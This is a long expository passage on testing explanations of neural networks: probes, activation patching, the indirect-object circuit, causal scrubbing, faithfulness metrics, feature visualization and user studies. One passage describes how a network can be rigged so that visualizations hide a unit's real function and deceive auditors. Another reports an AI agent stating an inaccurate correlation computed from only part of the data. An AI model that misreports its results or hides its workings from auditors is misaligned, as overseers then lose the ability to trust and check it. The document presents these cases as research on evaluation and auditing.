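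*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes separating research on interactive systems for particular groups of users from research on model-centered interpretability for faithful technical analysis. Research has already moved some way toward studying models' internals. Among the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 31 percent concerned concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19 percent concerned mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18 percent for feature attribution and saliency maps. But most of the practitioners they surveyed had used feature attribution, so the weaknesses of input-level tests still affect most of the explanations those practitioners produce.

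## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

Swapping the markers on an X-ray can show that a network relies on them, but not which parts of the network respond to them or what those parts do. To find that out, researchers study the network's activations and then change them.

### Why an accurate probe is not enough

Suppose an auditor trains a probe, a small separate classifier, on the activations of the X-ray program. From those numbers alone, the probe correctly detects whether an image has a metal tag in the corner 98 percent of the time. The activations evidently contain information about the tag, but the program may not use that information when it scores an image for pneumonia.

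Barez and colleagues describe three ways a probe can mislead. The information it finds may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A complex enough probe can also reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that in poorly designed experiments, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

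Any correlation between an activation and a concept has the same weakness. To show that the program uses the information it represents about the tag, the auditor has to alter the activations that carry it and see whether the score changes.

### Activation patching

The standard way to do this in language models is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". The method takes three runs:

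1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** She runs it on a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in".
3. **Patched run.** She runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations of one part of the model with those recorded in the clean run.

She then measures how far the patch has brought back "Paris". A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run:

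Recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 1.0) ÷ (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.70

The patch restored 70 percent of the difference. The researcher changed nothing else between the second and third runs, so the patched part must have caused the change. But its score can't be treated as its share of the total effect. A later part that receives the same information might also score 0.70, so the scores of different parts need not add up to 1.

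The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Researchers studying GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had added random noise to the numbers that represent the key words and concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with noise and found a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in a similar name instead, the peak almost disappeared. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never arose in training, a problem that deleting words from a text also has. They recommend swapping names, although they don't claim that the noise results were illusions. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak.

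### The indirect-object circuit

Patching one part at a time produces a list of important parts, while a circuit is a larger claim about how such parts work together. The most studied example in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* examined how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one in 99.3 percent of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

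The researchers concentrated on attention heads, components that move information from one word's position in a text to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. According to Wang and colleagues, three main groups of heads solve the task in three steps:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this information to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
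- Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Four other groups bring the total to 26 heads. Two help detect the repetition, one makes the right answer less likely, and one consists of backups.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backward from the output. They used a refinement called path patching, which replaces only what a head sends along certain connections, to see which heads affected the answer directly. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They separately checked what individual heads do. When they simulated a name-mover head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

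To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers knocked out every head outside it by replacing that head's activations with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The averages keep the sentence's grammar but lose the information about which name appears twice. The researchers then applied three criteria.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so it achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

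**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task and a researcher finds only one. That one will look faithful because it can do the task alone. But if she removes it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit will fail while the model still does the task with the other mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both and compared their performance. When they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, the circuit and the model performed similarly. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

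**Minimality** means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For each head in the circuit, the researchers found some condition in which removing it changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and some heads only just met it.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test, as Wang and colleagues say. Its faithfulness score also deserves less weight than it usually gets. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely, scored only 0.1 below the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, it looked at least as good as the larger circuit, but removing parts at random showed that it was much less complete.

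Backup heads can mislead anyone who tests a network by removing parts. When the researchers knocked out all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads began copying the name in their place. An auditor who saw such a small drop might wrongly conclude that the intact model did not use the name-mover heads.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the text, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not increase errors. This is good evidence because the test used ordinary text and an unaltered model, but they concede that someone could have thought of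 these examples without knowing the circuit.

The account leaves out much of the network. GPT-2 small has layers between its attention layers that process each position separately, and Wang and colleagues did not study what these contribute. Knocking out all of these layers except the first left the model unable to do the task.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

A high faithfulness score shows that a set of heads can do a task, but not that the description of what each head contributes is correct. Two other methods test that description. Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and answers "yes" if the patient is over 65 and has a fever. A researcher believes that one group of units records whether the patient is over 65, another records whether there is a fever, and a later layer combines the two.

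Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. The researcher runs the model on the notes of a 70-year-old with a fever, then replaces the age units' activations with those from an 81-year-old without a fever. Both patients are over 65, so the answer should still be "yes". Parts of the model that play no role in the hypothesis can take their activations from any patient. If the model's answers get worse, the hypothesis is incomplete. For instance, the age units might also carry the patient's exact age, and the model might use it.

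Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions, which test whether copying activations from one input to another changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. The researcher runs the model on the notes of a 40-year-old with a fever, but copies in the age units' activations from a 70-year-old without a fever. The answer for each patient alone is "no". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer "yes", as it would for a feverish patient over 65. That result would be hard to explain if the units held something unrelated to age. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of patients, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

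Interchange interventions are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which holds that a simple procedure is a faithful simplification of a network if changing a step in the procedure has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Some researchers would call an explanation mechanistic only if it covers the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this requirement would exclude most early work in the field, including research on induction heads.

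Both methods are hard to apply. A strict form of causal scrubbing treats every route through the network separately, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. This often makes it impractical, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Interchange interventions require the researcher to think of the right procedure, and there is no systematic way to choose which procedures to try, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

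### Scores that depend on how researchers remove parts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier studies that used patching or knockouts and found that no two had used the same procedure. Wang and colleagues had defined the indirect-object circuit partly by the connections between heads but had knocked out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead, the circuit scored much higher. In the test closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the typical score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing the knocked-out activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.

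Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In this invented example, a researcher tests a circuit on two sentences:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

In the example, dividing one average logit difference by the other gives 100 percent, even though the circuit does not match the model on either sentence. Averaging the two sentences' percentages gives 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues got 87 percent by dividing the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gives a substantially higher figure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that scores in the real data vary widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The indirect-object circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average,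 but not on many individual sentences.

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers are asking different questions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied a tiny network built to report what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the network, which suggests that the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. Earlier researchers had included the connection in the correct circuit and found that three automatic search methods did not fully recover that circuit. But the searches had replaced activations with those from other inputs. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit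 and ran the searches on individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

In their view, a circuit is therefore well defined only together with the method used to test it. Replacing activations with zeros tests how the indirect-object circuit helps the model decide that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages tests only how it helps the model choose between names. This is a reasonable reply to the criticism that the scores are arbitrary, but it makes a score such as 87 percent hard to interpret when the test method isn't given.

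### Patching that switches on unused pathways

Patching can change a model's output as predicted even when the explanation being tested misrepresents how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Researchers often patch a direction, a pattern across many units, rather than a whole head. This may activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that the model does not ordinarily use for the task.

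Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 in defense of an automatic method of searching for such directions, arguing in part that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side says what it wants an explanation for. That is fair to both sides, but an auditor has to choose between them based on her purpose. A direction that reliably changes the score may be all she needs to stop the X-ray program from using the tag. But it could mislead her about whether the program has been using the tag on real patients, because the direction may work through a dormant pathway.

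### Several explanations that all pass

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests would single out one explanation even under ideal conditions. They trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit instead of searching for a good one. The task was XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

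In one network with two hidden layers of three units each, the researchers found 85 different circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its units computed, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each procedure. Most of these explanations contradicted one another about what the network computes or where it does so.

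Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, although they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Their criterion for a circuit was also weaker than the full set of criteria Wang and colleagues used, since a circuit only had to give the right outputs by itself. Testing for completeness might eliminate some of the 85 circuits. But the 159 matches had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, so several contradictory explanations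 can pass even a strict causal test.

This may not matter for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An auditor has a harder task because she wants to know what a model will do on inputs she has not tried, and two explanations can agree on every case she tests but lead her to expect different behavior on other inputs.

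### A common benchmark

Even if scores depend on the procedure, researchers can compare methods by applying the same procedure to each. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) provides standard tasks for this. Some evaluate methods for finding circuits, and others evaluate methods for finding where a model represents a known variable, such as the age category in the patient's notes example.

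The results support attribution methods, which estimate the effect of patching instead of doing it. Testing every connection in a large model separately takes at least one run per connection. Edge attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the effects of all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass through the network. The estimate can be wrong when parts of the network interact in complicated ways, so it is useful to know that the method did well on the benchmark. But *MIB* found reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few features, are useful for locating variables that researchers already know about. Whether they help discover unknown variables is a separate question.

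A benchmark makes scores comparable but doesn't establish what they mean. A method could rank first by finding circuits that reproduce the model's behavior well, even if many other circuits would reproduce it equally well.

### A framework that includes people

Barez and colleagues propose judging every explanation on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
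| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing those parts has a real effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
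| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behavior? | Performance lost without them, and performance kept with only them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

These terms differ from those of Wang and colleagues, whose faithfulness score of 87 percent would count here as sufficiency, which is part of causal validity. Using several measures guards against relying too much on one. For example, the name-mover heads would get a necessity score of only about 0.05, because performance fell by only 5 percent without them. A reader who saw only that score would think the heads hardly matter. Barez and colleagues say that few circuits are all three of small, necessary and sufficient. They also want researchers to compare their results with simple baselines, such as removing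 the same number of randomly chosen parts, and to report failures as well as successes.

The last dimension uses the kind of evidence HCI researchers ask for. Its measures include how much better people predict the model's behavior with an explanation than without one, and how much more often they fix the model's errors. Prediction is the kind of proxy that misled researchers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on judging the fat content of meals. Fixing errors is much closer to what an auditor does. Neither one measures appropriate reliance, so a high score would not show that an explanation helps the radiologist with a patient.

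The framework is still a proposal, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. Studies with people are slow and expensive, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. Thresholds for success may also be arbitrary.

### Re-running the experiments

All of these tests depend on the experiments working as their reports describe. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Story is Not the Science* with a system of AI agents that reads a research project's report, runs its code, attempts to replicate its results, and checks whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They applied it to 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability. More than 90 percent had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80 percent had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

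The percentages cover all 30 projects, only ten of which came from human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, half by replicating established papers and half by investigating open questions, so the percentages are not failure rates for published research. The standard was also strict, since one failed checklist item in any of three runs counted against a project. Many of the failures were ordinary software problems, such as missing packages.

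Other failures affected the findings themselves. In one replication, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, but rerunning the experiment gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure from only some of the examples. The new figure was better, but a reader of the report could not have known that the original was unreliable.

Human experts using the same checklists agreed with the system more than 80 percent of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and raised 51 more. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running the code, agreement fell to about 45 percent. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer, so independent reviewers might agree with the system less.

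Testing explanations is harder when they come from AI agents, which may have memorized the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit by referring to published accounts. It names the main groups of heads and explains roughly what they do, but it credits the work to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An agent that can recite the circuit from memory could appear to discover it without running any experiments, so rediscovering famous circuits is a poor test of whether such agents can explain a model that nobody has studied.

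## Feature visualization and interpretability as interface design

Before researchers can test what a unit in a network does, they need some idea of what it responds to, which they can't get from a column of activation values. Between about 2017 and 2021, a group of researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere treated this as a problem of design as well as analysis. They published much of their work in Distill, an online journal whose articles could include interactive diagrams.

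### How feature visualization works

Suppose the auditor wants to know what one unit in the X-ray classifier detects. She could look at the training images that activate it most. But if they all show a metal tag, they probably all come from one hospital, so she could not tell whether the unit responds to the tag or to something else about that hospital's images.

Feature visualization avoids this problem by creating an image to activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the method:

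1. Start with an image of random noise and run the network on it.
2. For every pixel *x*ᵢ, calculate the derivative ∂*a*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *a* is the unit's activation. A saliency map does the same for the final score.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat. Olah and colleagues usually took 2,560 steps.

For most of their pictures, they raised the activation of a whole channel, which is one detector applied at every position in the image.

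These steps alone produce an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add regularization, constraints that keep the image closer to a natural one. One way is to maximize *a* − λ*R* instead of *a*, where *R* measures how much neighboring pixels differ and λ sets the weight of this penalty. This suppresses the noise but also discourages real edges.

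Another way is to move the image slightly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This favors shapes that activate the unit wherever they appear over patterns that activate it only in one exact position. They also adjusted the image's frequencies and colors instead of its individual pixels, which gave much better pictures in fewer steps.

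A third approach produces the most realistic pictures by constraining them with a second model trained on real images. But it is then unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the second model. Stronger regularization can therefore make a picture more plausible but less faithful to the network.

Olah and colleagues applied feature visualization to GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. Google's summary of their article (2017) describes features progressing through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

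A single picture can still mislead. For one unit, the method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then made several pictures at once, with an added term that rewarded differences among them. Some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such mixtures as a sign that single units might not be the right parts to study.

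### From pictures to interfaces

A picture of what a unit detects does not show how the unit affects the network's answer, as Google acknowledged in its 2018 announcement of the follow-up article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). According to the article, machine-learning researchers had developed methods for analyzing networks but neglected the interfaces that would make those methods usable. HCI researchers had begun to design interfaces for neural networks but had not engaged deeply with the methods. The article tried to address both methods and interfaces by combining three techniques.

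The first was feature visualization. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the interface replaced each unit's number with a picture of what the unit detects, such as a floppy ear or a snout, and sorted the pictures by how active the units were. Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

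The second was attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the answer. It is calculated by multiplying a unit's activation by the rate at which the score for a class rises with that activation. If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3, and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in activation, the unit's attribution is 0.6. Unlike a saliency map, which assigns attribution to pixels, this interface assigns it to detectors, and a user can trace it from one layer to the next.

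The third technique was grouping, which was needed because the first two produce far too much to look at. Suppose a layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions and 500 channels, so one photograph produces 98,000 activations. These can be arranged in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. The table often contains repeated patterns, because many channels become active together in the same places. Matrix factorization approximates the table with a few groups, each consisting of a map of positions and a set of channel weights. Six groups need only 6 × (196 + 500) = 4,176 numbers. The grouping loses information, and the groups are specific to that photograph.

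What to group depends on what the user wants to know. Grouping activations summarizes what the network detected, grouping attributions summarizes what caused its answer, and grouping derivatives summarizes what would change the answer. Olah and colleagues saw each interface as a set of such choices, including which layer to show, how to divide it and how to draw the result. Designers could then search for combinations that suited their purpose instead of inventing each display separately.

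"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" called its interfaces speculative and gave two reasons to doubt them: units might not have a consistent meaning across images, and attribution methods might be unreliable. It also proposed that a trustworthy interface should not lead users to false conclusions about the model. Testing whether an interface meets that standard requires experiments with people, and the article reported none.

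### Atlases and circuits

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) offered a broader overview of what a network has learned than a display built around one photograph can give. The researchers ran one million images through a network and collected the activations from each layer (Carter, 2019). A program then arranged a layer's activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture of each average. The Distill article also labels each cell with the class it most supports. Because each cell averages patterns across many units, the atlas does not depend on single units having clear meanings.

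Exploring an activation atlas could reveal a fault in the network. In one atlas, researchers noticed that the network associated noodles with woks more than with frying pans, and adding noodles to a corner of a photograph of a frying pan could make the network classify it as a wok. They used the atlas as an auditor might, to form a suspicion they could test by changing the input. But the display was not easy to read, and Google acknowledged in its post that an atlas could be overwhelming at first glance.

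In March 2020, Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of short invited articles and critical commentary. The first article, *Zoom In*, shifted the focus from what units detect to the connections between them. According to a summary of its claims, Olah and colleagues proposed that networks contain meaningful features connected by understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one example, a car detector received strong positive connections from window detectors in the upper part of its view and wheel detectors in the lower part. The diagrams let readers inspect these connections, though stricter tests of circuits came later.

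### Why Distill paused

Distill's founders wanted to help researchers get academic credit for explanations, visualizations and interactive articles. In 2018, its editors still thought the journal's main service was to make such work legitimate. In July 2021, the editorial team announced a one-year pause that might become indefinite, and said they no longer believed the journal could do this (Editorial Team, 2021). They thought open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded even when a journal published it.

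They also doubted that the lack of a journal had held authors back. The larger obstacles were the work such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required. The volunteer editors had given some early articles more than 50 hours of help with diagrams and writing. Several burned out, and reviews slowed.

The editors' roles conflicted as well. They coached authors whose work they might later have to reject. Because few people had the necessary skills, the editors also wrote a sizable share of the articles, which critics saw as self-promotion. In 2018 they expected conflicts of interest to shrink as the team grew. By 2021 they had held back several of their own articles to avoid the appearance of favoritism, and recommended that most authors publish independently.

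This account comes from the people who closed the journal, but the effort they describe is a practical reason why the two fields' methods are seldom combined. An interactive explanation of a model's internals needs both a designer and an interpretability researcher, and neither gets credit for the extra work in an ordinary conference paper.

### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

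Other researchers then tested feature visualization on people. In these experiments the correct answer comes from the network, so the experiments measure whether a display leads people to understand a unit correctly, rather than whether they like the display.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues published the first in 2021, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit in GoogLeNet, either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs that activated the unit strongly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, a task where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

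| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| One synthetic image | 65% |
| One photograph | 73% |

The synthetic images were clearly informative, but the photographs, a simple baseline, were more informative. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. The advantage held for experts and laypeople, and for most layers of the network.

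The task may have favored photographs, because participants made predictions about other photographs. If a unit responds to a metal tag and every tagged image comes from the same hospital, a participant can succeed by recognizing the style of that hospital's images. Synthetic images are supposed to help people distinguish what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it, but this task did not require that distinction.

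Later in 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to respond, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered part of a photograph with a square, in two different places, and asked participants which square changed the unit's activation more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should be able to tell. Participants were right 60 percent of the time with no reference images, 68 percent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs and other alternatives. The difference between the synthetic images and the alternatives was well within the experiment's margin of error. The synthetic images therefore helped, but they showed no clear advantage over the alternatives on the task for which they should have been best.

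In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger and more accurate networks have clearer units. They used more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Participants did not find any of the newer networks easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some seemed harder. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a consistent difference.

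None of these experiments asked participants to find a fault. A person might predict most units well and still overlook the one that responds to the tag, or predict poorly but notice something odd that deserves a test. The results do suggest that researchers should compare an elaborate display with a few real examples before assuming the display helps.

### Pictures that hide what a unit does

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a developer could make feature visualization produce almost any picture. They added a few units to a network to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. When the input is a photograph, the original unit works as usual. When it is an artificial image, another part of the network takes over and steers the process toward a picture the developer chose.

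A dishonest supplier could use this trick to make the X-ray classifier's tag detector look like a lung detector. The network's answers for real patients would stay the same, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the change. Like the models altered to detect when a researcher has deleted words from a text, the trick exploits the difference between ordinary inputs and the unusual ones that an interpretability method creates.

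Most auditors will not face deliberate sabotage, so the results for unaltered networks matter more. Geirhos and colleagues compared how a network processes a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. The two activated quite different units through much of the network, even though both led to the same answer. A synthetic image may therefore activate a unit through a pathway that photographs seldom use, much as patching can activate a dormant pathway. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about a network, feature visualization guarantees very little about how the network responds to other images.

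These results weaken the case for relying on the pictures alone, but the pictures can still suggest hypotheses. Olah and colleagues had checked their pictures against real photographs from the start.

### Later interfaces for researchers and users

As researchers turned to language models, they began using feature browsers, which give each feature its own page. A page usually shows a short label, the passages that activate the feature most, and the words it makes more likely. The pages mostly use real examples, the kind of evidence that did better in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes such a system in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model, labeled each feature automatically, and let users change the model's output by turning features up or down. Automatic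 labeling can describe far more features than people could read about, but anyone who relies on the labels is trusting another explanation that could be wrong.

In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers introduced a diagram of circuits called an attribution graph. It shows the features that were active for one prompt, with arrows for their estimated effects on one another and on the next word. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove weak connections and group related features by hand. Olah and colleagues faced the same compromise between detail and readability with the Labrador photograph, and in both cases someone decides what to group together.

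Few such tools are for ordinary users, but Yida Chen and colleagues built one for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes on the activations of an open chatbot to read what it had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social class. A panel beside the conversation showed these inferences as they changed. When users corrected an inference, the system shifted the activations to match, which changed the chatbot's answers. The changed answers are some evidence that the chatbot uses the information, which the probes' accuracy alone would not show.

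The researchers asked 19 people to use the system. Participants valued seeing the inferences, which helped them notice biased answers, and they felt more in control. These findings are mostly self-reports from a small group, so they do not establish that the dashboard leads to more appropriate reliance. But the display gives users information they can act on. For example, someone who sees that the chatbot has taken her for a child knows why its advice is so simple, and can change it.

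*From Prompts to Patches* (2026), a short CHI paper, extends the idea to designers. It argues that treating an AI system as a humanlike partner who takes written instructions keeps designers away from its internal workings. It proposes a vocabulary for designing systems that would instead let people work directly with features inside a model, an approach it calls Hidden Layer Interaction. This use of interpretability differs from explanation. A musician can use a control because she likes what it does, even if its label describes the underlying feature badly, but an auditor needs the label to be accurate.

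### The cat-and-car unit, read again

The unit that produced cats, foxes and cars became a standard example of polysemanticity, where a unit responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, which *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units. On this view, researchers can learn little from single units and have to recover the directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

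In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, disputed this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Cammarata describes opening the grid of pictures, which had been public for nine years, and asking for a few seconds what one thing the unit might detect. He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows toward the chin, and the front of a car can have a similar outline. The *Hindustan Times* (2026) reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a Doberman or the shell of a snail.

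Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures have a similar explanation, in which a unit begins with one meaning and develops related ones. One unit in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He concludes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". A reader's comment on the earlier post about superposition had similarly said that a direction can have a simple meaning that a researcher doesn't recognize, such as the entropy of a physical system.

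In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a unit's activation) have one main function. He reports similar results for far larger models, with details to follow in a technical paper.

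With a sample of 500, the 70 percent figure has a margin of error of about four points either way. The result depends much more on what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought the essay's definition was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Mowshowitz adds that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not comparable. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. He also works for a company whose business depends on models being interpretable.

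People who look hard enough for a common meaning can find one in almost any set of pictures. The label "V shape" is credible only if it predicts the unit's response to images that weren't used to choose the label. Researchers could test this by adapting Borowski and colleagues' experiment. They could give some participants the label "V shape" and others "cats and cars", then ask both groups about new images such as a folded napkin or a round-faced cat. They could also alter the outline of a car and measure the change in activation. The Doberman and the snail offer some support, but a few examples chosen by the person who proposed the theory are weaker evidence than a test on images that someone else selected.

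Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that newer vision networks are no easier to interpret is also in tension with Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower, more recognizable units, but the two do not directly conflict. Most of Cammarata's recent evidence comes from language models, and he had AI tools and time to investigate, while participants in the vision study judged each unit from a few images. A unit may have a clear meaning that a few images do not convey.

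Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. Researchers may understand part of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, and units act in combination. An auditor who knows that one unit detects V shapes still has to find out what the network does when that unit and many others are active together.

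## Whether one standard can replace the other

A single standard would make research on explanations simpler. If faithful explanations always helped people, interpretability researchers could skip user studies. If helpful explanations were always faithful, HCI researchers could skip tests on the model. But examples from both fields fill all four combinations of faithfulness and utility:

| | Helps with the task | Does not help |
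|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | An auditor learns that a COVID-19 classifier relies on side markers, and rejects it. | People see exactly how a model prices apartments, and correct its worst error less than people who don't. |
| **Unfaithful** | A red outline on the lung, which the program ignored, leads a radiologist to a real infection. | A rigged explanation hides a model's use of a sensitive feature, and an auditor approves the model. |

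The columns depend on who is using the explanation: the truth about the metal tag helps the auditor but could mislead the radiologist.

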